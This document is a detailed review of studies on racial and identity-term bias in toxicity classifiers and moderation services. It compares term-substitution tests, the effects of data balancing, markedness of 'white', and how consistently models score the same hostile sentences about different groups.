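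| Term | Found in this share of toxic comments | Found in this share of all comments | Comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

"Gay" is almost exactly like term A in the example above. "Black" and "white" are both close to the average for all comments, and a naive Bayes classifier would score "white" very slightly higher than "black". Yet in August 2017 Perspective scored "I am a black man" 0.14 higher than "I am a white man".

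The mismatch has several possible explanations. Perspective's deployed models also learned from other sites, where the counts may have differed, and Google's statement that most comments with race terms were toxic may refer to that larger collection. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and harmless comments about colours could hide a skew in comments about people. Finally, the counts combine comments of all lengths, but Dixon and colleagues found that the imbalance varied with length, so the counts may not reflect the imbalance among comments as short as "I am a black man".

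### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues tested whether the imbalance caused the bias by removing the imbalance. For each of the most skewed terms, they added harmless text containing the term until the share of toxic examples with that term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the added text from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments with these terms were scarce. Of the 1,000 passages they checked, 99.5 percent were harmless.

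The new text came to 4,620 passages, less than 4 percent of the original data. As a control, the researchers trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages to check whether any extra non-toxic text would help. They trained each version ten times and tested it on ordinary comments and on 77,000 template sentences.

| | Original data | Random text added | Balancing text added |
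|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of gaps in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of gaps in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

Each gap is the difference between an identity term's error rate and the overall rate. Balancing the data cut the sum of the gaps in false positive rates by 29 percent with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments, while adding random text increased it slightly. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias. Most of the bias remained, however, and because the sum combines all the identity terms, it doesn't show whether results for "black" improved along with those for "gay".

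### Perspective's first and sixth versions

Jigsaw used the same balancing method on Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the service's first and sixth versions term by term. The table restates their average equality gap as the percentage of times a harmless sentence with the term scores at least as high as one with some other identity term. A term that doesn't shift the score would get about 50 percent.

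| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 97% | 91% |
| heterosexual | 87% | 76% |
| black | 76% | 82% |
| African American | 45% | 66% |
| African | 46% | 57% |
| white | 52% | 52% |
| Hispanic | 40% | 52% |

The scoring of sentences with "gay" improved more than these figures show. In the first version, a toxic sentence about another group scored higher than a harmless sentence with "gay" only 57 percent of the time, slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. In the sixth version, it did so 84 percent of the time. Harmless sentences with "gay" still scored higher than nearly all other harmless sentences, but far fewer of them scored as high as toxic ones.

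Harmless sentences with "black" still scored below nearly all toxic ones, but they became more likely to score higher than other harmless sentences, as did those with "African American" and "African". Part of this increase may come from the measure itself, which compares each term with all the others. When harmless sentences with "lesbian" and "heterosexual" fall in the ranking, others must rise. The measure can't show whether the scores for "black" went up in absolute terms, but "black" ranked well above "white" both times.

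Borkan and colleagues saw the same pattern in real comments shorter than 100 characters. The sixth version did better for most groups but not for Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless training text for either group. This fits the Wikipedia counts, where "black" looked nearly balanced, so a method that looks for skewed word counts would not correct the bias associated with it.

The word "heterosexual" also suggests that a term's own frequency doesn't fully explain its score. It was rarer in the toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, yet Perspective's first version ranked harmless sentences containing it as more toxic than 87 percent of the others. The network may have treated it like "homosexual", which appears in similar sentences. Slurs and insults that appear in similar sentences to "black" could have raised its score in the same way, but neither study tested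 this.

Across real comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little. Upward bias was strongest for Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for men, Christians and Asian people. Borkan and colleagues observe that the first three groups are frequent targets of attacks online.

### Five commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested the five commercial services compared earlier, including Perspective, for the same problem. They used four labelled datasets and compared results for eight groups, including Black, Asian and Latinx people but not white people. They ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and repeated them that summer with consistent results.

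The table below gives a version of the AUC, in percent, for comments from Civil Comments. Each figure comes from an equal mix of comments about the group and comments from the whole dataset, so it falls if the service scores the group's comments too high or too low.

| Service | Black | Asian | Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86 | 92 | 95 |
| Google | 66 | 72 | 73 |
| Microsoft | 58 | 70 | 64 |
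| OpenAI | 73 | 80 | 87 |
| Perspective | 87 | 91 | 98 |

All five services did worst on comments about Black people, but results differed more between services than between groups. Perspective did better on comments about Black people than Google or Microsoft did on comments about any of the three groups. The Latinx figures are based on only 130 comments, compared with 4,230 for Black people. On ToxiGen, the mostly machine-written set, the order of the groups varied by service. OpenAI's figures for the three groups were within one point of each other, while Microsoft and Perspective did worst on text about Latinx people.

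The audit found that the services tended to flag acceptable text about Black people too often and miss hate against Asian and Latinx people. Microsoft's service missed the most hate against these two groups.

#### Swapping the terms

Comments about different groups differ in more than the group term, so Hartmann and colleagues also ran a substitution test. They replaced 34 terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority, such as "black" with "white" and "Muslim" with "Christian". This gave 25,738 pairs of sentences based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain, a collection of real social media posts.

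The largest and most consistent gaps were for gay, bisexual and trans people. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its majority counterpart on average. Terms for Black people scored higher than "white", but by a comparatively small amount. Terms for Asian people showed little upward bias, and terms for Latinx people scored lower than their white counterparts in most samples and services. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

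The Latinx result is less certain than the others because the swap changed more than the race term. It replaced "latino" with "white man", "latina" with "white woman" and "latinx" with "white person", and the added noun may have affected the score. In an example where only one word changed, "Being Latinx is fun" did still score lower than "Being White is fun". The average scores across the services were:

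| Sentence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Being White is fun | 0.33 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 |
| Being Latinx is fun | 0.24 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 |

Here "White" scored highest, the opposite of the 2017 result for "I am a white man". So the order of race terms depends on the sentence around them, though a single sentence doesn't outweigh the averages.

The gaps were mostly smaller on hateful text than on harmless text. Amazon's service had the strongest bias, against Muslim and Jewish terms, but this bias disappeared on hateful text. As in the worked example, Hartmann and colleagues explain that the group term can't add much when other words have already pushed the score close to its maximum. The group term therefore matters most in harmless posts, where a higher score can only do harm.

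#### Which words drove the mistakes

The audit's third experiment masked words and rescored the text to estimate how much each word had contributed to a wrong decision. "Black" was among the five strongest contributors to Perspective's false positives on ToxiGen. The top five for OpenAI included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians", and the top five for Amazon included "caucasian". Terms for majority groups can therefore cause false positives too.

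Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a minority group accounted for 27 percent of Microsoft's false positives, 20 percent of Amazon's, 18 percent of Google's and 15 percent of OpenAI's, but only 6 percent of Perspective's. Perspective's lower share may be a result of the years of public criticism and rebalancing it had been through. Slurs in harmless contexts accounted for another 23 percent of its false positives, however, so the lower share doesn't mean that Perspective was free of bias.

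Uneven training data would explain why a service scores "black" too high and "latino" too low, and the audit offers this explanation for the missed hate against Asian and Latinx people. Research data does show such an imbalance. Among the HateXplain sentences in the substitution test, 71 percent of those with a neutral term for Black people were labeled toxic, as were 97 percent of those with a term for Muslims. But the figure for Latinx terms was 76 percent, based on only 45 sentences, so a service trained on HateXplain alone would be unlikely to score them lower than terms for Black people. The companies don't publish their training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for their services.

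#### Naming white people

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and services from Google and Anthropic on seven datasets, some made up of film and television content. For each of nine groups, including white people, they divided the false positive rate on text about the group by the rate on the whole dataset. A ratio above 1 means the services wrongly flag text about the group more often than text in the dataset as a whole.

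The result was above 1 for seven of the nine groups, with slight variation across the services. The seven included both white and non-white people, but not straight people or Christians. Similarly, in the WILDS results described earlier, false positive rates were nearly equal for comments about white and Black people, and much lower for those about Christians.

In real comments, much of the increase seems to come from the topic of race itself. Comments that mention white people are often about race relations, and many name another race too, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the word "white". In Perspective's template sentences, where the topic stayed the same, "white" had almost no effect and "black" had a clear one.

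### Four language models in 2026

Language models learn from far more text than the older classifiers did, including many harmless sentences about every large racial group. If a shortage of such sentences caused this bias, language models should show less of it. The substitution test by Wang and Song, described above, suggests that they do. It covered DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

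GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people, but the excess was only 3.6 points when the wording was identical. The 10.4 percent came from 13 statements, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs, so at most five mistakes account for the excess. The 95 percent confidence interval for the excess is 0.2 to 7.8 points, so it could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Gaps in false positives for the other models and groups also mostly shrank towards zero when the wording was the same.

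The excess compares Black people only with HateCheck's six other groups, which don't include white people. Older classifiers also scored several of those groups too high. A model that scored all seven groups equally high would show no excess for any of them, even if it scored "white" much lower.

Some gaps in missed hate remained when the wording was identical, but not for Black people. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex but not immigration status, Hy4's excess for immigrants rose to 6.7 points. Its excess for women fell to 6.7 points, a drop too small to rule out chance. Word counts alone can't easily explain why leaving a group out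 of the definition increased misses while including one had no clear effect.

These are small, general-purpose models from Chinese developers, not the systems that Meta or OpenAI uses for moderation. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its sentences may be in the models' training data, which would make the models look less biased than they are on new text.

### How much of the original bias is left

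The bias against harmless mentions of gay people was the clearest case in 2017, and it was still large in commercial services in 2024. The bias against "black" was smaller from the start and has probably shrunk since 2017, when Perspective's gap was 0.14. By 2024 the average gap across many sentences and five services was comparatively small, and in 2026 the only sign of the bias was a handful of mistakes by one language model. These studies used different sentences and measures, so they show the general direction of change but not its rate. The 2026 test also doesn't establish whether current language models treat "Black" and "white" alike.

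The original bias does not apply to every minority, either. The 2024 services tended to score Latinx terms lower than "white", and they missed more hate against Latinx and Asian people. For these two groups, missed hate is the main problem, and lowering the scores of race terms further could make it worse.

The older associations will outlast Perspective. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups". Researchers have also used Perspective's scores as training labels for other classifiers, so harmless sentences that Perspective scored too high became examples of toxic text for those classifiers.

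## Whiteness as the unstated default

American writers tend to specify a president's race when the president is Black but seldom when the president is white, so "white president" is an unusual phrase. This habit is another possible explanation for uneven toxicity scores, besides a shortage of harmless examples. A language model may misjudge sentences that describe people as white because its training data contains few such sentences, regardless of what it has learned about white people.

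### Marked and unmarked terms

Linguists call this habit markedness. The idea comes from grammar, where the plural "presidents" is marked because it has an extra ending and the singular "president" is unmarked. According to *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, Lévi-Strauss extended the idea beyond grammar in 1963, and Waugh applied it to gender and race in 1982. Waugh noted that US texts usually don't mention white people's race but often mention other people's.

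Suppose a collection of articles mentions white presidents 900 times and Black presidents 100 times, and writers state the race in 2 percent of the first group of mentions and 40 percent of the second:

| | White presidents | Black presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 18 | 40 |
| Race left out | 882 | 60 |

In the articles, "Black president" appears more than twice as often as "white president", although white presidents get nine times as many mentions as Black presidents. When the articles use "president" alone, the president is white 94 percent of the time. A model trained on them learns a lot about white presidents, almost all of it from sentences without the word "white".

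It is hard to measure how often texts leave white people's race unstated, because that requires knowing their race from another source. Counting the word "white" doesn't help, because it is also a colour. The word was slightly more common than "black" in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, but both counts included the colours.

Some indirect evidence comes from vision-language models. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared such models' descriptions of images of Black and white people. The models often used "Black" and "African-American" when describing Black people but didn't use "white" or "Caucasian" when describing white people.

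*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For white faces, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" above "a photo of a white person" 51, 54 and 33 percent of the time in three sets of images. In two of the sets, the general caption outscored the race-specific one significantly less often for other groups. CLIP therefore leans towards white as the default, but only partly, since the caption with "white" still scored higher for about half or more of the white faces.

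### The baseline in a substitution test

Researchers can also treat white as the default by using "white" as the baseline in a substitution test, whether or not the model they are testing has a preference like CLIP's. *Lost in Moderation*, for example, compared minority terms with majority ones, so it measured how much the score for "Black" differed from the score for "white".

Using the score for "white" as the baseline suits a study of whether minorities fare worse than the majority, but it can't measure how the word "white" itself affects a score. If "my neighbour" scores 0.10 and both "my white neighbour" and "my Black neighbour" score 0.30, the gap between the races is zero, even though naming either race triples the score.

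Comparing race terms only with each other doesn't show how any of them scores against text that doesn't mention race. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) replaces each of nine race terms with another from the same list, but the list has no option to leave race out. Perspective's near-average result for "white" in the template tests is also relative to other identity terms, so it doesn't show how "white" compares with no identity term.

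Some comparisons change more than race. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective scored a harmless sentence 0.32 when it began "As a Black woman" and 0.03 when it began "As a French man". The gap could come from race, nationality, gender or a combination of them.

The choice of baseline can even reverse a result. *From Minds to Models* (2026) measured the sentiment of responses from three GPT models, on a scale from −1 to 1, under eight racial conditions and a control. Five of the racial conditions are shown here:

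| Condition | Average sentiment | Compared with "European" | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 0.60 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Asian | 0.54 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| African American | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Latino | 0.39 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.27 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| Control | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0 |

Treatment in the African American condition looks worse when the baseline is "European" and better when the baseline is the control. With only 42 responses per condition, differences smaller than about 0.2 could easily be due to chance, so neither comparison is reliable.

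### Sentences that name white people

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge a sentence's sentiment differently when its race term changes. It did not measure toxicity, and a model that wrongly rates a sentence as negative might still give it a low toxicity score.

They used three sets of templates, which they filled with terms for white, African American, Asian, Hispanic, American Indian and Pacific Islander people:

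- Amazon: 3,300 sentences, a third each positive, neutral and negative, such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage."
- NS-Prompts: 48,840 neutral job descriptions based on Wikipedia, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."
- Regard: 5,555 short statements about a person, such as "___ was a pimp", with positive, neutral and negative labels.

The researchers fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on a separate set of 11,855 sentences, training each model five times. To check whether this training had caused the results, they also prompted six models that had not received it to rate the Amazon sentences.

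The measure is a gap in false positive rates. A false positive here is a neutral or positive sentence that the model rates as negative:

gap for a group = the group's false positive rate − the average rate of all six groups

If a model made this mistake on 20 percent of the sentences about white people and 10 percent of those about each other group, the average would be 11.7 percent and the gap for white people would be 8.3 percentage points. The researchers calculated a second gap the same way for sentences that a model wrongly rated as positive.

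The fine-tuned models gave these results for sentences naming white people:

| Templates | Wrongly rated negative | Wrongly rated positive |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than average in most models | Less than average in all models |
| NS-Prompts | More than average in RoBERTa and Llama 2, near average in the others | Less than average in all models |
| Regard | More than average in many models, by smaller margins | Less than average in many models |

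Sentences naming African Americans often showed the same pattern. On Amazon, the gap for African Americans was smaller than the gap for white people and appeared in fewer models. On Regard, the two groups' gaps rose and fell together in several model families. Prompting gave noisier results, but in most cases the models again wrongly rated sentences about both groups as negative more often than average.

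Averaged over the three template sets, the largest difference between any two groups in wrongly negative ratings was 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, but only 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. For wrongly positive ratings, it ranged from 8.9 to 15.4 points. White people had either the highest or lowest rate of wrongly positive ratings every time, and of wrongly negative ratings 58 percent of the time. The most consistent finding is therefore that the models seldom mistook sentences naming white people for positive ones.

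Judging by the sentence counts, the templates seem to have used only one term for white people, compared with two for African Americans and three for American Indians. This weakens the result, because a quirk of that one term could affect every "white" result.

Some templates also change meaning with the race term. "It was a splendid show of white heritage" sounds like white nationalist rhetoric, and a model that rates it as negative may be right. On the job descriptions, which don't have this problem, most models had almost no gap in wrongly negative ratings for white people.

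### The argument that the gap is an artefact

Kohankhaki and colleagues don't believe that the models are biased against white people. Their argument has these steps:

1. English web text usually leaves white people's race unstated and often states other people's.
2. The templates state everyone's race.
3. A template sentence with "white" is therefore less like the text that the models learned from than the same sentence with another race term.
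4. Models make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of text.
5. So the extra mistakes on "white" sentences come from the way the test is worded, not from bias against white people.

Step 3 doesn't follow directly from the first two. "White cartoonist" may be rare compared with the number of white cartoonists, but "Pacific Islander cartoonist" is probably even rarer. If rarity alone caused mistakes, sentences about Pacific Islanders should show at least as large a gap. Kohankhaki and colleagues single out white people, African Americans and, in some models, Asian people for higher rates of wrongly negative ratings.

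There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. Unfamiliar wording could explain why a model makes more mistakes, but not why the mistakes go in one direction. If "white" only made the ratings noisier, the models should have wrongly rated more sentences as positive as well as negative, but wrongly positive ratings fell. The argument lacks a reason why models would rate unfamiliar sentences as negative, and the experiments don't test for one.

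Results for other default groups partly support the argument. In prompting tests on gender and sexuality, sentences about men and heterosexual people showed a similar pattern, although the results for men were less often statistically significant. Markedness might also explain why Perspective's first version ranked harmless sentences containing "heterosexual" so high for toxicity, even though the word was uncommon in toxic comments. But the classifier that Garg and colleagues tested scored "Some people are straight" close to zero, although straight people are also an unmarked group.

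### Rival explanations

#### "White" appears in discussions of racism

DeepMind's researchers noticed a similar pattern in their Gopher model five years earlier, but explained it differently. For *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they had Gopher continue 34 sentence openings, such as "The ___ man was very", with either a race term or nothing in the blank. They scored the sentiment of only the continuations, so the race term in the opening couldn't affect the score directly.

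Continuations had low average sentiment when the opening included "White" or "Black", and slightly positive sentiment when it named no race. Nouns that were especially common after "White" included "racist", "privilege" and "racism", while those after openings without a race term included "life" and "car". The researchers concluded that because white is the assumed default, writers name it mostly when discussing race and racism.

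This explanation starts from the same writing habit but doesn't depend on unfamiliar wording. In this explanation, the model has seen "white" often enough in sentences about unpleasant subjects to learn the association. That would explain why the mistakes tend to be negative and why "white" and "African American" show the same pattern. It would also mean that the gap reflects uneven training data, not just a fault in the test.

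OpenAI's GPT-3 had similar associations. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) collected the descriptive words GPT-3 produced for each race. The top word for "White" from the largest version was "Supremacy". Top words for "Black" included "Monster" and "Thug".

Writers also identify people as white in crime reports. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, found that the model was most likely to describe criminal suspects as "white" or "black". Crime reports are negative but not usually toxic, so if they cause part of the gap in sentiment, that part may not carry over to toxicity scores.

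Studies of training text give this explanation only partial support. For *The Pile* (2021), a large collection of text for training language models, researchers measured the sentiment of words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The average was negative for all four racial groups, possibly because news articles often use such phrases to describe suspects. It was most negative for "black" and second most negative for "white". *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that, for most demographic terms, sentences containing the term were neutral or slightly positive on average in every collection it studied. Only sentences with "black" were consistently more negative. These averages would predict a gap for African Americans, but not an equal or larger one for white people.

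Sentiment in model-generated text isn't consistently lowest for "white". An earlier version of *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki et al., 2024) cites GPT-3 as a precedent, stating that the sentiment of its text was generally lower for white people than for other groups, including Black people. But OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that "Black" had the lowest sentiment in five of the seven models it tested. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) also found the most negative words for Black people, and similar results for white and Asian people.

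#### The models are biased against white people

A model biased against white people should show that bias however a sentence indicates their race. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) used first names instead of race terms. Most of the systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher scores for joy. The scores showed no sign of bias against white people when the sentences didn't use the word "white".

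This makes a general bias against white people unlikely, but it isn't decisive. The systems were older than most of those Kohankhaki and colleagues tested, and names also suggest class and age. Kohankhaki and colleagues add that two studies that identified race without naming it in the text didn't find the unusual pattern either. One of those studies was about chest X-rays, so it provides little evidence about language.

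A user can lose a harmless post containing "my white neighbour" because the phrase is unusual, because it resembles arguments about racism, or because the model is biased. Since the post is lost in each case, the difference between an artefact and a real bias matters less for moderation than it might seem. The artefact argument does imply that such mistakes are rarer in practice than in templates, since few real posts name white people in this way.

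#### Any change of wording affects the answer

Models can also change their answers when an edit has nothing to do with race. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent of the time. They also repeated a study of pain treatment that had reported racial disparities. Harmless edits had effects matching four of the five statistically significant demographic ones.

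*Quantifying Social Biases* (2022) found that rewording test templates without changing their meaning could change the measured bias in toxicity detection by up to 127 percent. A substitution test therefore also needs a baseline for how much the score moves after an edit that shouldn't affect it.

However, random sensitivity can't easily explain the results for white people. It would push the ratings in different directions across models and templates, but the ratings for white people leaned the same way in nearly all of them.

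### What "a CEO" would add

Kohankhaki and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. To confirm it, they would probably have to train a language model from scratch on text that mentions race equally often for people of every race, and repeat the tests. They left this for future work because of the cost and the difficulty of building such a dataset. A small model might be enough, since RoBERTa showed the pattern with 125 million parameters. But someone would still have to add the missing race terms to billions of words of text, usually without knowing the race of the people in it.

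A cheaper option, which they also propose, is to compare a sentence about "a CEO" with the same sentence about "a white CEO". Adding "a Black CEO" separates the effect of naming any race from the effect of naming a particular one:

effect of naming white = score for "a white CEO" − score for "a CEO"

effect of naming Black = score for "a Black CEO" − score for "a CEO"

These three versions can't distinguish unusual wording from everything else that "white" brings with it. A fourth could help. Being right-handed is also a default that people rarely mention, but it has no connection with racism. For a model that assumes CEOs are white, the explanations predict different ratings:

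| Explanation | "a white CEO" | "a Black CEO" | "a right-handed CEO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Worse than "a CEO" | Close to "a CEO" | Worse than "a CEO" |
| Discussions of racism | Worse than "a CEO" | Worse than "a CEO" | Close to "a CEO" |
| Bias against white people | Close to "a CEO" | Better than "a CEO" | Close to "a CEO" |

The last row makes sense because a model that assumes a CEO is white and is biased against white people should also rate "a CEO" badly. If the model gives a bad rating only when the word "white" appears, the word itself is causing the rating.

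In practice the results would be less clear-cut, because more than one explanation may be true. Kohankhaki and colleagues also warn that text without a race term reflects a mixture of people, not only white people, and that researchers would need to know which groups a given model treats as the default.

Perspective's 2017 toxicity scores allow a rough comparison between naming no race, naming "white" and naming "black". Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a man" was among the lowest-scoring phrases. "I am a white man" and "I am a black man" both got high scores in August 2017, so naming either race seems to have raised the score, and naming "black" raised it more. A test that used "white" as its baseline would have found only the difference between the "white" and "black" scores.

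In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller version with recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but measured trust instead of toxicity. Each model had to decide how much to believe a person's report about the colour of a chip. The report stayed the same, but the description of the person varied. Some descriptions named a race, some gave an irrelevant trait such as being left-handed, and one was just "another participant".

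Irrelevant traits made the models more likely to treat the report as worthless, so part of the effect came from describing the person at all, but race could add much more. In one case, a model dismissed the report in 13 percent of sessions when the person was not described, 17 percent when he was a white schoolboy and 77 percent when he was a Black schoolboy. This model treated "white" almost like no description, as one would expect if white were its default.

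The model's explanations for its decision often included a statement that it wouldn't take race into account. This points to safety training that makes a model cautious around certain words. Kohankhaki and colleagues' models largely lacked such training. The caution depended on the word used. In English, 65 percent of one model's explanations for dismissing a report from "a Black participant" mentioned identity. In Spanish, none of the explanations mentioned identity when the term was *negro*, but 70 percent did when it was *afrodescendiente*.

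Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report. The larger OpenAI model, when given little time to reason, dismissed 47 percent of reports from white people and 35 percent of those from Black people.

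## When the same insult is judged by the race it targets

A post that insults a racial group stays up if its toxicity score is low. A race term that raises scores causes false positives in harmless posts, but it also makes insults against that group more likely to be removed.

### OpenAI's filter and 356 adjectives

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, measured this protection in the moderation filter that OpenAI was using in January 2023. His publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative think tank. He combined 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour with 19 templates, which gave 6,764 sentences for each group term, and averaged the filter's hate scores for each of 78 terms. "Disabled people" came first and "wealthy people" last. Some of the racial and ethnic terms ranked as follows:

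| Term | Rank among 78 terms (1 = highest average hate score) |
|---|---|
| Blacks | 2 |
| Asians | 5 |
| Arabs | 13 |
| Hispanics | 16 |
| Latinos | 17 |
| African Americans | 19 |
| Whites | 25 |
| Native Americans | 26 |
| Chinese | 34 |
| Japanese | 36 |

The filter protected "Whites" less than "Blacks", "Asians" or "Latinos", but slightly more than "Native Americans". Rozado concludes that it was often, but not always, more protective of groups that the political left sees as disadvantaged. The exceptions he discusses are political groups, the elderly, the poor and the less educated, but the low rank of Native Americans is another exception.

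The word used for a group could matter as much as the group itself. "Blacks" ranked 17 places above "African Americans", and "Asians" ranked 29 places above "Chinese". "Blacks" and "Whites" have the same grammatical form, so they make a fairer comparison than most pairs in the list.

Ranks also don't show how large the gaps were. Even for women and men, whose scores differed clearly, Rozado found that the group explained only about 8 percent of the variation. The adjectives and templates, alone or in combination with the group, explained the rest. He got similar results with other templates and with adjective lists of 26 to 820 words.

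Few people post sentences like these, however, and real hate often contains no negative adjective. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services tended to miss hate against Asian people, although "Asians" ranked fifth in Rozado's test. Rozado also charts the average score as the likelihood that the filter flags a sentence, but the two can differ. If every sentence about two groups scores above the threshold, the filter flags both groups equally often, even if one group's average is higher.

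Rozado had no human judgements to compare the scores with, so the gap between "Blacks" and "Whites" could mean that the filter was too lenient about insults to white people, too strict about insults to Black people, or both.

### How OpenAI trained the filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its content filter. Early versions classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The filter also flagged "all immigrants.", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, so HateCheck may no longer be a fair test of the filter.

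To reduce the bias, the researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled the sentence hateful when the subject was a group, such as "Latino", and safe when it was an object, such as "black blanket". They wanted the model to learn that an identity term and a negative adjective can be hateful together, but that neither is hateful alone.

The filter's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 after OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples, and to 0.843 after it added 60,000 labelled examples from real use. The score combines precision with the share of hateful texts caught, across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The higher scores show better detection but don't show that bias fell, and the researchers say they couldn't fully remove the bias.

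Rozado's test sentences have almost the same form as OpenAI's templates. Training on those templates should raise the scores of insults to the groups OpenAI put in the blank, and may raise them less for groups it left out. Markov and colleagues give only "Latino" as an example, so we can't tell from their paper whether OpenAI also used "white". If OpenAI rarely or never used it, that could explain part of the gap between the scores for "Blacks" and "Whites", even if no one there decided that insults to white people matter less.

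Another weakness of the method, at least as the paper describes it, is that the templates about real groups are all insults. The method can therefore teach a model that "black" is harmless before "blanket", but not that "black women" is harmless in an ordinary sentence.

The endpoint's current model dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the model may still have this kind of bias and describes the same remedy. The document defines hate as content that promotes hate based on race, among other traits, and doesn't single out any race. By that definition, an insult to white people counts as much as the same insult to Black people. The low rank of "wealthy people" is less of a problem, because wealth isn't on the list of protected traits.

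### Seven systems, the same hostile sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger test of this kind, with 1.3 million sentences and seven systems: Perspective, the OpenAI and Mistral moderation endpoints, and four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Developers have since released several generations of newer models.

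Each hostile sentence started with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a phrase such as "are criminals". Most also included incitement, from a vague demand to act to a call for extermination. Every group got the same 7,668 hostile sentences. Twenty of the 125 group terms were racial, including slurs. The researchers asked the general-purpose models for a rating and a decision but didn't define hate speech, so each model applied whatever standard it had learned.

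The systems gave the same text very different scores. Hostile sentences about "Asians" averaged 0.999 on Mistral's endpoint but 0.627 on Perspective. Sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur averaged 1.0 on Mistral's endpoint and Claude but 0.810 on Perspective. Only one of these terms is a slur, so the figures don't show that Black people get more protection than Asian people. Fasching and Lelkes chart the scores for "blacks", "whites" and "Latinos" but don't discuss them, and their main conclusions are about differences between systems.

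Across all seven systems, racial terms averaged 0.786, compared with 0.737 for religious groups, 0.576 for social classes and 0.500 for groups defined by an interest, such as animal rights activists. The systems therefore protected racial groups more than most others, although the slurs among the racial terms probably raised their average.

#### When the threshold moves with the group

Two sentences with the same score can get different decisions. For each model and group, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score above which the model was more likely than not to flag a sentence. This threshold was about 0.40 for every group with OpenAI's endpoint and 0.629 with Mistral's, so any unequal treatment by these two systems must come from the scores.

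The general-purpose models had different thresholds for different groups. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and more than 0.6 for slurs against Black people. It would usually flag a sentence about Christians or Asians that scored 0.55, but not one with an anti-Black slur and the same score. But Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its threshold for them is less certain. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained the most severe anti-Black slur, so their thresholds for it were effectively zero.

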